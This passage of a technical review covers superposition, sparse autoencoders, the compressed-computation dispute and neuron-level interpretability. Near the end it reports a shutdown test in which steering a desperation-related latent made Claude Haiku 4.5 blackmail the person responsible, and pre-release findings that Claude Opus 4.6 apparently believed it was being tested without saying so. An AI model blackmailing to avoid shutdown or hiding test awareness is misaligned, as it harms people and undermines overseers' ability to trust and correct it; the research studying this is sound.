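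With m neurons, the reading for each pair averages over about mp² of them. A share p of these also connect to any given third input, so when one member of the pair and one unrelated input are active, the reading is about p when it should be 0. Each additional unrelated active input adds about p more. A smaller p reduces this error, but m must grow as 1/p² to keep the same number of neurons per pair. With 1,000 inputs, 4,000 neurons and p = 0.1, each pair has about 40 neurons, and one unrelated input adds about 0.1 to the reading. The 4,000 neurons provide approximate ANDs for all 499,500 pairs, or about 125 per neuron.

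Hänni and colleagues set p = (log d)²/√m and prove that, for fixed k, a width of about (log d)⁸/ε² is enough for every pair and every allowed input. If the inputs are in superposition, interference between them makes the required width grow roughly as √d/ε². Errors would build up over many layers, so for deeper computations Hänni and colleagues alternate AND layers with layers that push each value back towards 0 or 1. A deep logical circuit with n gates in each layer then needs a width of about n^(2/3)k², ignoring logarithmic factors, although Shi and colleagues note that the argument for this is only a sketch.

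These formulas describe growth as d becomes very large, and they are a poor guide to networks of practical size. For a million features, (log₂ d)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰, as Shi and colleagues calculate. Using one neuron per pair would take 5 × 10¹¹, only twenty times as many. For 1,000 features, the formula gives about 10⁸ neurons, or 200 times as many as one per pair. The example with 4,000 neurons is so much smaller because it requires only that errors be small on typical inputs, while much of the width in the theorem is needed for a guarantee that covers every pair and every input.

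### How much width computation needs

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies lower bounds on the number of neurons needed. It considers a family of tasks, each an ordered list of d′ pairwise ANDs, and a single architecture that must be able to perform any task in the family given suitable weights.

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. It is easiest to follow for a simpler family of tasks, in which the network outputs its d input features in a new order. There are d! possible orders, and each needs different weights, so the weights must contain at least log₂(d!) bits. For 1,000 features, that is about 8,530 bits. A layer of m neurons reading m numbers has m² weights, so a single layer with one bit per weight would need at least 93 neurons.

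By the same reasoning, computing d′ ANDs requires on the order of d′ log d′ bits. If the number of layers and bits per weight are fixed, the width must be at least of order √(d′ log d′). Storing which of the d′ outputs are on takes only about log d′ dimensions, provided that few are on at once. An architecture of width m that must be able to compute any list of ANDs can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features, far fewer than it can store. The bound applies to every activation function, and it holds even if the network makes some errors, as long as the network is right on more than half of the inputs that should turn on one of the listed outputs.

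Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to this limit, with about √d′ log d′ neurons. It gives exact answers when at most two inputs are on, and the number of neurons needed rises exponentially with the number of active inputs. The construction gives each output its own random set of neurons, called an output channel, and sends both of the output's inputs there, whereas Hänni and colleagues give each input a random set. This works well when each input contributes to few outputs. Inputs that contribute to many outputs would crowd the channels, so the construction handles them separately.

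The widths in the two papers seem to conflict, but they apply to different problems. For a million inputs in superposition, the universal-AND width √d is about 1,000, ignoring logarithmic factors and ε, while √d′ is about 700,000 because there are about 5 × 10¹¹ pairs. Computing all pairs is one fixed task, so no weights are needed to specify which ANDs to compute. Someone chooses a particular pair later by picking a readout, and Hänni and colleagues don't count the readout's weights. Adler and Shavit's bound therefore limits the range of tasks that an architecture can learn, and a network for one particular task may be much smaller. Shi and colleagues point out that accepting approximate answers doesn't explain the difference, because rounding any answer with an error below one half makes it exact.

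### ANDs in untrained networks

Neither construction shows that training would find it. But Hänni and colleagues prove that every pairwise AND can be read from a wide layer with random, untrained weights. To read the AND of inputs 1 and 2, one adds the activations of the neurons whose weights for these inputs have the same sign, subtracts the activations of those whose weights have opposite signs, and rescales the result.

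If only input 1 is on, the weight for input 2 has no effect, so both groups have the same average activation and the difference is about zero. If both inputs are on, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. For normally distributed weights with a standard deviation of 1 and no other active inputs, the average activation is 0.80 in the same-sign group and 0.33 in the opposite-sign group. Other active inputs add noise, which shrinks as 1/√m when the readout averages over more neurons.

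A probe can therefore read "French and about contract law" from a layer that never learned to combine the two. It can also read the exclusive-or of two features, which is 1 when exactly one is on, because this equals f₁ + f₂ minus twice their AND. Hänni and colleagues suggest that this may explain why earlier probes could recover arbitrary exclusive-ors of concepts from language models. Running the same probe on an untrained copy of the layer, with the same inputs, would show how much of its success is due to training. Even if training accounts for much of it, later layers may not use the combination.

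Training on the AND task can produce a layer closer to the random one than to the sparse construction. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a layer of 1,000 neurons so that the 4,950 pairwise ANDs of 100 inputs could be read out, with three inputs on at a time. After training, every neuron read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 and −0.25, in no visible pattern. The readout for a pair added the neurons that gave both inputs the same weight and subtracted those that gave them different weights, much like the readout for random weights. Newgas argues that this dense code works better than the sparse one when few inputs are on, because every neuron contributes to every AND and more of the noise averages out.

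With ten or more inputs on, training often led to poorer solutions. In some, training changed only the readout and left the layer's weights at their random starting values. Output channels also occur in small networks trained on particular lists of ANDs, according to follow-up work that Adler and Shavit describe. The task therefore seems to influence which kind of sharing develops.

### The compressed-computation dispute

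A series of papers on a simpler function, the ReLU itself, shows how easily one can mistake something else for computation in superposition. It began with Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, who needed a test case for a new way of taking networks apart. Most methods look for directions in a network's activations. Theirs, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits the trained weights into components that satisfy three requirements:

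- the components add up to the original weights;
- only a few of them are needed to reproduce the network's output on any one input;
- each component is simple, which means that it involves few directions and few layers.

For each input, the method estimates how much each component affects the output, runs the network with only the most important ones, and adjusts them until the result matches the full network's output. On a network that stores five features in two dimensions, it recovered one component for each feature.

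The new test network had 50 ReLU neurons and 100 input features, each usually zero and otherwise between −1 and 1. For every feature x, it had to output x + ReLU(x). A skip connection, which carries the input past the neurons, supplied the x, so the neurons only had to compute ReLU(x) for each of the 100 features. The trained network had a lower loss than one that gives each of 50 features its own neuron and ignores the other 50.

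The decomposition found a component for each of the 100 functions, although some components also handled part of a second feature. Braun and colleagues could switch off half of the components with little effect on the output, as long as they kept those for the active features. They called the phenomenon compressed computation because they suspected it depended less on sparsity than computation in superposition should.

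Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the skip connection. The features entered a 1,000-dimensional vector along fixed random directions that overlapped slightly, so the skip connection also passed small amounts of each input to the wrong outputs. The neurons' real target was therefore

ReLU(x) + Mx

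where x is now the whole list of inputs and M is a table of small numbers that mix them.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M. Ignoring a feature adds an average squared error of 1/6 when it is active, so ignoring half of the features gives an average error of 1/12, or 0.083, per active feature. The network did no better than this on sparse inputs without the mixing term, and its advantage with the term grew with the size of M up to a point. A network trained with mixing lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it, which rules out the explanation that mixing only helped training find a good solution. Bhagat and colleagues did not fully explain how the network exploited the mixing, and Shi and colleagues note that the results come from single training runs. The results are still strong evidence that the lower loss did not come from computing 100 ReLUs with 50 neurons.

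Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the skip connection and changed the loss. With the usual squared-error loss, the network again learned half of the features and ignored the rest. When they raised the error to the fourth power instead, it learned all 100 about equally well. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had a similar effect.

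The loss exponent matters because sharing neurons replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Fifty errors of 0.1 add up to half as much as a single error of 1 when squared, but only 1/200 as much when raised to the fourth power. Ignoring features altogether gave 28 times the trained network's fourth-power loss.

In the trained network, each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. The weights from a feature to its own neurons were about 0.34, and its weights to the other neurons were about −0.02, so the network had in effect given each feature a binary code. The decoder was nearly a scaled pseudoinverse of the encoder, which is the linear map that comes closest to undoing the encoder.

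To test the code, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one feature's activations onto another feature's neurons. The decoder's largest output switched to the second feature for every pair with codes of equal length. They also rebuilt the network from the codes and three numbers: one weight for neurons in a feature's code, one for all other neurons, and a scale for the decoder. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times the original's. Codes they designed themselves worked about as well when the overlaps were small, so the particular code that training found doesn't seem to be special.

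This is much better evidence than a low loss alone, because it includes an intervention and an account of how the weights produce the output. It is also evidence that the network can process several features at once, as well as store 100 functions. Each feature was active 2% of the time, so about 60% of inputs had two or more active features, and a network that could process only one at a time would have failed on most of them. But the computation is approximate. To limit interference, the network outputs only about 81% of the correct value when a single feature is active. The task is also very simple, and the result depends on a loss function that language models don't use.

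*Neural networks learn bloom filters* (Gibson, 2026) describes a related result, in which a small network trained to identify its active inputs also learned a sparse binary code. A Bloom filter is a data structure that records each item by switching on several shared positions. It gives a false alarm when other items have switched on all the positions of an absent item. False alarms in the universal-AND construction arise similarly.

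### Holding inputs over a delay

In the networks so far, features compete for space only with other features of the same input. Sharma, Proca and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Superposition and Feature Geometry of RNNs under Memory Demands*, studied networks in which they also compete with the past. A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a single vector, the hidden state, from each step to the next. In the simplest version,

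hₜ = W_h hₜ₋₁ + W_x xₜ

where xₜ is the input at step t and hₜ is the hidden state. At every step, W_h transforms whatever the state already contains. An input that arrived s steps ago therefore lies along the direction W_hˢW_x, and the same feature has a different direction at each age.

Sharma and colleagues trained such networks to repeat each input after a fixed delay. With a delay of three steps, the state has to keep the current input and the previous three available, even if it has only two dimensions. A fully linear network learned to rotate and shrink old inputs, so that their directions spiralled in towards zero. When the output passed through a ReLU, the network could do better, because it could store inputs that were not yet due in the half of the plane that points away from the readout, where the ReLU sets their negative readings to zero. Each input rotates into the readout's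 direction when it is due, so the output contains one past input at a time.

Like the pentagon, this arrangement works only if active inputs rarely arrive close together. When two do, the sum of their directions can look like a single input whose age differs from both.

Sharma and colleagues also gave the two-dimensional networks five features to remember. Shi and colleagues report that the networks kept all five with no delay, three with a delay of one step, two with a delay of two, and one with a delay of three or more. Each remembered feature needs one direction for every age from zero up to the delay, so the state holds 5, 6, 6 and 4 directions at delays of zero, one, two and three. The networks tended to keep a feature for the whole delay or drop it entirely. These counts come from selected solutions, and only between 8% and 54% of the trained networks, depending on the experiment, had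 the geometry that Sharma and colleagues analysed.

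## Reading many features out of Claude with sparse autoencoders

In the toy networks, researchers chose the features themselves. In a language model, they have only the activation vectors and must estimate both the feature directions and which features are active on each token. This problem is called dictionary learning. A popular tool for it is the sparse autoencoder, a separate small network that learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few directions in a large dictionary. Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders to look for features in its Claude models.

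### How a sparse autoencoder works

Researchers run the model on a large amount of text and collect the activation vectors h from one layer. For each vector, the autoencoder's encoder calculates a strength for every entry i in a dictionary of N entries:

zᵢ = ReLU(⟨uᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ)

The decoder then adds up the dictionary's directions vᵢ, each scaled by its strength:

ĥ = c + z₁v₁ + … + z_N v_N

Training adjusts the encoder directions uᵢ, the decoder directions vᵢ, the biases bᵢ and the offset c to reduce the average of

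L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁‖v₁‖ + … + z_N‖v_N‖)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most strengths to zero, and λ sets its weight. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) multiply each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction. Otherwise, training could lower the penalty by making the directions longer and the strengths smaller, without changing the reconstruction.

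The dictionary size N is usually much larger than m. Researchers choose N, so it is not an estimate of d, the number of features in the model. Many researchers call the dictionary entries latents, which leaves open whether they match the model's features.

Suppose the activation vector has two numbers and the dictionary has three latents. The encoder and decoder use the same directions, every bias is −0.2, the offset is zero and λ is 0.4. For h = (3, 1), the encoder calculates:

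| | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−0.6, −0.8) |
| Inner product with h | 3 | 1 | −2.6 |
| Strength after the bias and ReLU | 2.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The decoder outputs (2.8, 0.8). The squared error is 0.08 and the penalty is 0.4 × 3.6 = 1.44, which total 1.52. Strengths of 3 and 1 would rebuild the vector perfectly but give a higher total, 1.6, so training makes the strengths too small, an error called shrinkage. For h = (−1.2, −1.6), only latent 3 is active, at 1.8. The three latents can share two dimensions only if few of them are active together, because at strengths of 0.6, 0.8 and 1 their contributions would add up to the zero vector.

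Later designs change how the encoder enforces sparsity. TopK keeps the k largest strengths and sets the others to zero, so it needs no penalty and causes no shrinkage. Without the biases, TopK rebuilds (3, 1) exactly when k = 2 and gives (3, 0) when k = 1. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of active latents, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. JumpReLU gives each latent its own threshold and leaves strengths above it unchanged.

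To interpret a latent, researchers find the texts that activate it most and write a description, often with the help of a language model. They can check the description on new texts. They then steer the model by clamping the latent (holding it at a chosen value during the forward pass) and see whether the output changes as they would expect from the description.

### The first detailed demonstration

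Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 MLP neurons. Many of the neurons were hard to interpret. For instance, a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

Bricken and colleagues had first tried to avoid the problem by training models in which only a few neurons, sometimes just one, could be active at a time. This prevents superposition, but the neurons still responded to unrelated things. They explain why with the example of a single on/off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each of which predicts a different next token. If the neuron responds to one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or 0.82. If it responds to two, the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Mixing features therefore lowers the loss even without superposition.

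They then collected 8 billion activation vectors from the 512 neurons and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. They studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. Some of its latents each responded to a single recognizable kind of text, such as Arabic script or DNA sequences, and did not correspond to any one neuron.

Other dictionary-learning methods search more thoroughly for the best sparse combination, but Bricken and colleagues worried that they might recover information the model itself cannot use. A sparse autoencoder's encoder, like the toy network's decoder, is closer to what one layer of a model can do. The argument is reasonable, but Shi and colleagues point out that its proponents have not tested it.

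### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model released in March 2024. They trained three dictionaries, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, on the residual stream halfway through the model. In each, fewer than 300 latents were active on the average token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations.

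About 2% of latents in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest were dead, meaning that none of 10 million sample tokens activated them. This left the largest dictionary with about 12 million working latents. Most latents were not copies of neurons. For 82% of a sample from the smallest dictionary, no neuron in the earlier layers had a correlation above 0.3 with the latent.

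One latent was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in a short Python program. It also responded to similar mistakes in two other programming languages, to division by zero and to invalid inputs, but not to the same misspelling in ordinary English. When Templeton and colleagues clamped it to three times its usual maximum on a correct program, Claude predicted an error message. When they clamped it to a large negative value on the faulty program, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the mistake. In a better-known example, clamping a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge to ten times its maximum led Claude to describe itself as the bridge.

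These results are good evidence that the later layers respond to the directions roughly as the descriptions predict. They don't show how often such interventions work, because the researchers selected successful examples and tuned the strength of each intervention by hand, as Shi and colleagues note.

### What the number of active latents shows

The Claude study supports the claim that a single vector represents many features on one input. The researchers counted active latents on each token separately, so averaging over inputs can't explain the result. If every vector held only one item, a dictionary with millions of latents could give each common item its own latent, and only one would need to be active per token.

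The figure of 300 depends on how the autoencoder was set up, so it doesn't measure how many features Claude has active. A larger λ would have produced a smaller number, and in a TopK autoencoder the researchers set the number themselves. Some of the active latents are so weak that Templeton and colleagues doubt they mean much, and up to 35% of the variance is missing from the reconstruction. Even random directions can rebuild much of a vector if enough of them are active. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) fixed a dictionary's directions at random values and trained only the rest of the autoencoder. With 160 latents active, it still explained 58% of the variance in a layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google.

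Models trained on records of chess games give a cleaner answer, because the correct board position is known. According to Shi and colleagues, Karvonen and colleagues (2024) found that linear probes could reconstruct the board from such a model's activations with a score of 0.98 out of 1, so the contents of many squares must be readable at once. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, and dictionaries trained on an untrained copy of the model scored 0.01. The result doesn't require superposition, since a chess position may have fewer features than the model has dimensions.

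The size of the Claude dictionary also does not show how many features Claude stores. Twelve million latents far outnumber the dimensions of a residual stream, but several may describe the same feature. The Gemma Scope paper, which presents a public collection of more than 400 dictionaries, warns that finding 30 million latents would not prove there are 30 million features.

A feature can also be active without affecting the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) gives an example with latents from a transcoder, a related tool that approximates a model's MLPs. On a prompt about the color of grass, two latents related to green were active on the same token, and the texts that activated them most looked alike. Inhibiting one changed the answer from "Green" to "Red". Inhibiting the other had no effect on this answer, but when the question was about green's hexadecimal code, inhibiting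 that latent changed the answer to the code for blue. The first latent appears to contribute to naming the color and the second to writing its code.

Both representations were present at once, but only one mattered for each answer. A count of active latents may therefore overstate how many features influence a given output. The Claude steering experiments don't show how many do, because they changed one latent at a time, often on texts where that latent was normally inactive.

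### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A wider dictionary often replaces one latent with several narrower ones, which is called feature splitting. Some researchers interpret the narrower latents as finer features, as Cunningham and colleagues did with several latents for apostrophes in different contexts. But splitting can also occur when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which Makelov and colleagues generated data with two round clusters in 100 dimensions and treated each cluster as a feature. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower training loss than the best possible dictionary of two. To show that split latents are separate features, researchers would need evidence that they affect the model differently. Shi and colleagues found no study that shows this for the latents that Makelov and colleagues saw split in GPT-2.

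In feature absorption, a latent fails to activate on some inputs that have its feature. Suppose "begins with S" and "is the word *short*" are perpendicular features of strength 1. A faithful dictionary represents the word "short" with two active latents, whose strengths total 2. Alternatively, the "short" latent can use the sum of the two directions as its own direction. The encoder direction for "begins with S" then becomes the first feature's direction minus the second's, which gives 1 − 1 = 0 on this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, but the sparsity penalty falls from 2 to 1, or to 1.41 if it accounts for the longer direction, as in the Claude study.

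Chanin and colleagues found a case like this in Gemma 2 2B. A latent for words beginning with S did not activate on "short", and a latent specific to that word carried the spelling information instead. Setting the specific latent to zero lowered the model's score for the correct first letter, relative to the other letters, by more than 6. No other latent changed it by as much as 0.5. When they removed the "begins with S" direction from the specific latent, its effect disappeared.

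Absorption means that the list of active latents can omit features that are present. One remedy is the Matryoshka autoencoder, which trains small parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so general latents have to represent their features without relying on specialized ones. In a test on first-letter spelling, this reduced the absorption rate from 0.49 to 0.05 and lowered explained variance by two percentage points. Nearly all the evidence on absorption in language models comes from first-letter spelling, so it is unclear how common the problem is elsewhere.

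Dictionaries that are too small have the opposite problem, hedging, in which they merge features that tend to occur together into one latent. A merged latent might still describe a model correctly, because networks themselves can give related words, such as "December" and "Christmas", overlapping directions.

### Different dictionaries and the unexplained remainder

If a dictionary recovers the model's own features, retraining it from a different random starting point, or seed, should give the same latents. Shi and colleagues report mixed results. In one comparison of two dictionaries with 3,072 latents each, 94% of the latents in the first had a counterpart in the second with an overlap of at least 0.7. But Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) found that only some latents reappear reliably. These stable latents carried most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The unstable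 ones were mostly rare and tied to surface details of the text, and they clustered in subspaces that did reappear. Different runs may therefore capture the same information and differ only in the directions they use to represent it.

Latents can also be combinations of simpler parts. Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary, and it explained 55% of the variance in those directions with about four active entries for each. This makes it hard to treat an active latent as a single thing the model represents.

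The part of the activations that a dictionary fails to reconstruct is sometimes called dark matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with the reconstruction, which leaves this part out, usually made a language model predict text about as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computing power. Leo Gao, who works on sparse autoencoders, broadly agreed. Neel Nanda, another interpretability researcher, replied that converting the loss into computing power is difficult, and guessed that the dictionaries could still be useful.

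Larger dictionaries help, but perhaps only up to a point. For Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the unexplained share of the variance with

0.186 + 2.708 / N^0.317

According to this formula, going from 16,000 latents to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%, and no dictionary of this kind would get below 18.6%, though that limit is extrapolated from the sizes tested. The errors are also partly systematic. Their size on a given token is largely predictable from the activation vector, and larger dictionaries tend to have large errors on the same tokens as smaller ones.

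Variance is also an imperfect measure of what is missing. In 2024, Braun and colleagues found that one dictionary used 593 latents for a cluster around a single high-variance direction, even though disturbing that direction barely changed the model's output after the first token. When they trained a dictionary to preserve the output as well as later activations, it used two latents for that cluster. Anthropic researchers have since built the Jacobian lens, which chooses directions by their effect on the output.

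### High scores from nearly random directions

Korznikov and colleagues tested whether good scores show that a dictionary has found real features. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Some features were much more common than others, as in real text. Four types of autoencoder each explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the directions while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all belonging to the most common features. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of the directions, while BatchTopK recovered three of the 3,200. Features can thus be recoverable even when most methods miss them, and explained variance doesn't show whether a method has found them.

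They then trained dictionaries on real activations from Gemma 2 2B but limited how much some parts of the dictionaries could change. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep an overlap of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

| Test | Fully trained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy in predicting when a latent is active from its description | 0.90 | 0.87 |
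| Accuracy in detecting a named concept from one latent | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

In the editing test, a successful change might move Paris to Japan while leaving its inhabitants speaking French.

The constraint still lets a direction learn a good deal about a feature. In this model's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by about 0.02, but a direction that keeps an overlap of 0.8 with its starting point can still have an overlap of 0.6 with any chosen direction perpendicular to that point. Fixing the decoder directions completely hurt performance more, with the variance explained falling to 0.58 and the editing score to about 0.6. But the accuracy in detecting a concept from one latent barely changed, so that test is a poor measure of whether the directions are right. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, one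 is likely to match a given concept by chance.

Other tests do distinguish learned directions from random ones. Shi and colleagues report that the trained dictionaries' advantage grew when the detector could use five latents, and that random directions were much worse for controlling how GPT-2 identifies who receives an object in a sentence. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluations, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

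In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Meloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that several interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead fish. They argue that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. People are also easily persuaded by apparent patterns. In a study of the language model BERT, annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of sentences that most activated random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets.

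### Circles and curves

A sparse autoencoder assumes that each feature has one direction and a strength, but some features have a different shape. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, two open language models, represent the days of the week around a circle in a two-dimensional subspace. If the days are numbered from 0 to 6, an idealized version puts day t at

(cos(2πt/7), sin(2πt/7))

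Moving forward one day is then the same rotation from any starting day. A dictionary can cover the circle with several latents, each for a particular day or range of days, but the list of latents doesn't show that the days form a circle.

A circle is also poorly suited to holding several alternatives. The sum of the points for Monday and Wednesday lies in the direction of Tuesday, at 1.25 times the usual length, so two active values can look like a third, as in the pentagon network. A circle works best when it holds one value of one variable at a time, although a vector with many dimensions has room for many such variables at once.

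It is less certain that models calculate with the circles. In Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, copying the circular component from one run into another had most of the effect of copying the whole layer. Shi and colleagues explain that this shows the circle is sufficient when the rest of the layer is removed, not that the model normally uses it. GPT-2 small has clear circles but answered only 8 of 49 questions about days correctly. A circle also might not be a single feature, since Prieto and colleagues showed that compressing twelve correlated features, one for each month, produces a similar shape.

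Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, studied a task in which the model counts characters. The model represents the count as a position on a curve that bends through several dimensions, and it manipulates this curve to do the task. A single direction would make neighbouring counts hard to tell apart, while a perpendicular direction for every count would use up many dimensions. The curve is a compromise that gives neighbouring counts similar vectors and distant counts clearly different ones. The dictionary divides the curve into pieces, with each latent responding to a range of counts.

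Bhalla and colleagues (2026) found the same kind of coverage in Llama 3.1 8B. For the curve representing years, most dictionaries had some latents for particular decades and others for the last digit. Adding latents kept improving the reconstruction well past the number of dimensions the curve occupied. One quantity can therefore activate several latents, which is another reason not to treat the number of active latents as the number of things represented.

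### The method in late 2026

Simpler methods usually work better for detecting a concept that someone can name in advance. Shi and colleagues describe a comparison on 500 concepts in which linear probes, and even the plain difference between average activations with and without the concept, beat dictionary latents. Another study varied the amount and quality of the training data and found that probes built on dictionaries did worse on average in every condition. The main remaining advantage of a dictionary is that it can suggest concepts nobody thought to look for.

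Two leading laboratories now put less emphasis on the larger aim of breaking a model down completely into understandable parts. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving specific safety problems. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update*, dated December 3, 2026, described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team has also begun to study model cognition at other levels of abstraction. One reason Lindsey gives for the change is present-day safety needs, because newer models solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and Anthropic needs to investigate cases in which its models have misbehaved. Researchers also disagree about which parts a model should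 be broken into. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that individual neurons are already understandable.

A newer tool uses ordinary language instead of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary of features. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a language model to describe an activation vector in words and a second copy to rebuild the vector from the description. During pre-release checks on Claude Opus 4.6, this revealed cases where the model apparently believed it was being tested but did not say so. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, which doesn't guarantee true descriptions, and the researchers confirmed their findings with other methods.

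Anthropic still used dictionary latents for such investigations in 2026. In one test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 normally recognizes the test and refuses. Anthropic strengthened several desperation-related latents with similar descriptions, and only one of them made the model blackmail the person.

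## Whether single neurons already carry single concepts

Researchers began training sparse autoencoders because individual neurons in language models seemed too mixed to interpret. In 2026, several groups reexamined the neurons and found them easier to interpret than earlier work had suggested. Some of these researchers also argue that superposition was the wrong explanation for the mixing. Judging that argument requires distinguishing superposition from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features.

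### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, one per neuron. The feature directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71).

| Features on | Neurons before rotation | Neurons after rotation | Readings along the rotated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 0, 1 | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |
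| 1 and 2 | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 | 1, 1 |

Both neurons now respond to both features, so they are polysemantic. There is still no superposition, because the directions remain perpendicular.

Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random starting weights can put several features on the same neuron, and noise or a training penalty that favours sparse activity can keep them there. If 100 features each settled on one of 100 neurons at random, about 26 neurons would get two or more features and about 37 would get none. With 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would still share a neuron.

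It is safer to infer polysemanticity from superposition than the reverse. If every neuron responded to at most one feature, a layer of m neurons could hold at most m features, so a layer that holds more must have some polysemantic neurons.

One reason to expect features to line up with neurons in an MLP layer is that the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the activations before it changes the result. In the table, the ReLU doesn't change the unrotated activations, but it turns (−0.71, 0.71) into (0, 0.71). If feature 2 can vary in strength, then (0, 1.41) could afterwards mean that both features are on or that feature 2 alone is on at double strength. Researchers use the term privileged basis for axes that the architecture singles out in this way. No such function acts on the separate dimensions of the residual stream, so there is little reason to expect its features to line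 up with them.

### Shared and dedicated neurons in the Pythia models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues searched for individual features in the MLP neurons of seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that can read at most k neurons. With k = 1, the probe uses only the neuron that best predicts the feature. They tested more than 100 features, including parts of speech, programming languages and people's occupations.

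"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" searched the early layers of language models for neurons that each respond to one of 21 word combinations, such as "social security", but not to either word in other combinations. Many neurons seemed to do this almost perfectly. On a wider range of text, however, the same neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One neuron in the smallest model responded to both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

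The model can still tell the phrases apart by combining neurons. Three neurons in one layer responded to "social security". Each also responded to other inputs, sometimes more strongly, but those inputs rarely activated all three. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. Gurnee and colleagues believed this was the first example of superposition among the neurons of a real language model.

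Word combinations are well suited to this kind of sharing because only one two-word phrase can end at any given token. The layer can therefore store a very large number of phrases without representing two of them at the same position. Much like the pentagon network, it stores many features together but uses them one at a time.

The middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to the overall context, including one for French and one for the programming language Go. The Go neuron responded to "return" only in Go code, although many other languages use the word. A context such as French can occur alongside many other features, so interference would do more harm than it does for word combinations.

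Gurnee and colleagues also set the French neuron to zero. In the smallest model, this raised the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely affected other text. In the largest, removing a French neuron raised the loss by only 0.2%. The models therefore use these neurons, but the largest evidently has other ways to process French.

A probe that needs several neurons doesn't necessarily indicate superposition. A model might represent "athlete" with a separate neuron for each sport, in which case only one of them would respond to a given athlete. In a shared code like the one for "social security", all the neurons respond together. But neurons responding together isn't proof of a shared code, because a feature such as "living female soccer player" would also activate three single-concept neurons for "living", "female" and "soccer" together.

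### How the strongest examples mislead

Researchers usually label neurons, like latents, from the texts that activate them most. For the neuron that responded to "prime factors", a search of 10 billion tokens found that 16 of the top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those examples would miss nearly everything else the neuron responds to. Gurnee and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, a term from earlier work on BERT.

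Good test scores can mislead in a similar way. One neuron identified scientific paper titles with an F1 score above 0.95 out of 1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Yet paper titles accounted for less than half of its activations. Most of the rest were section titles, which were too rare in the random comparison text to affect the score.

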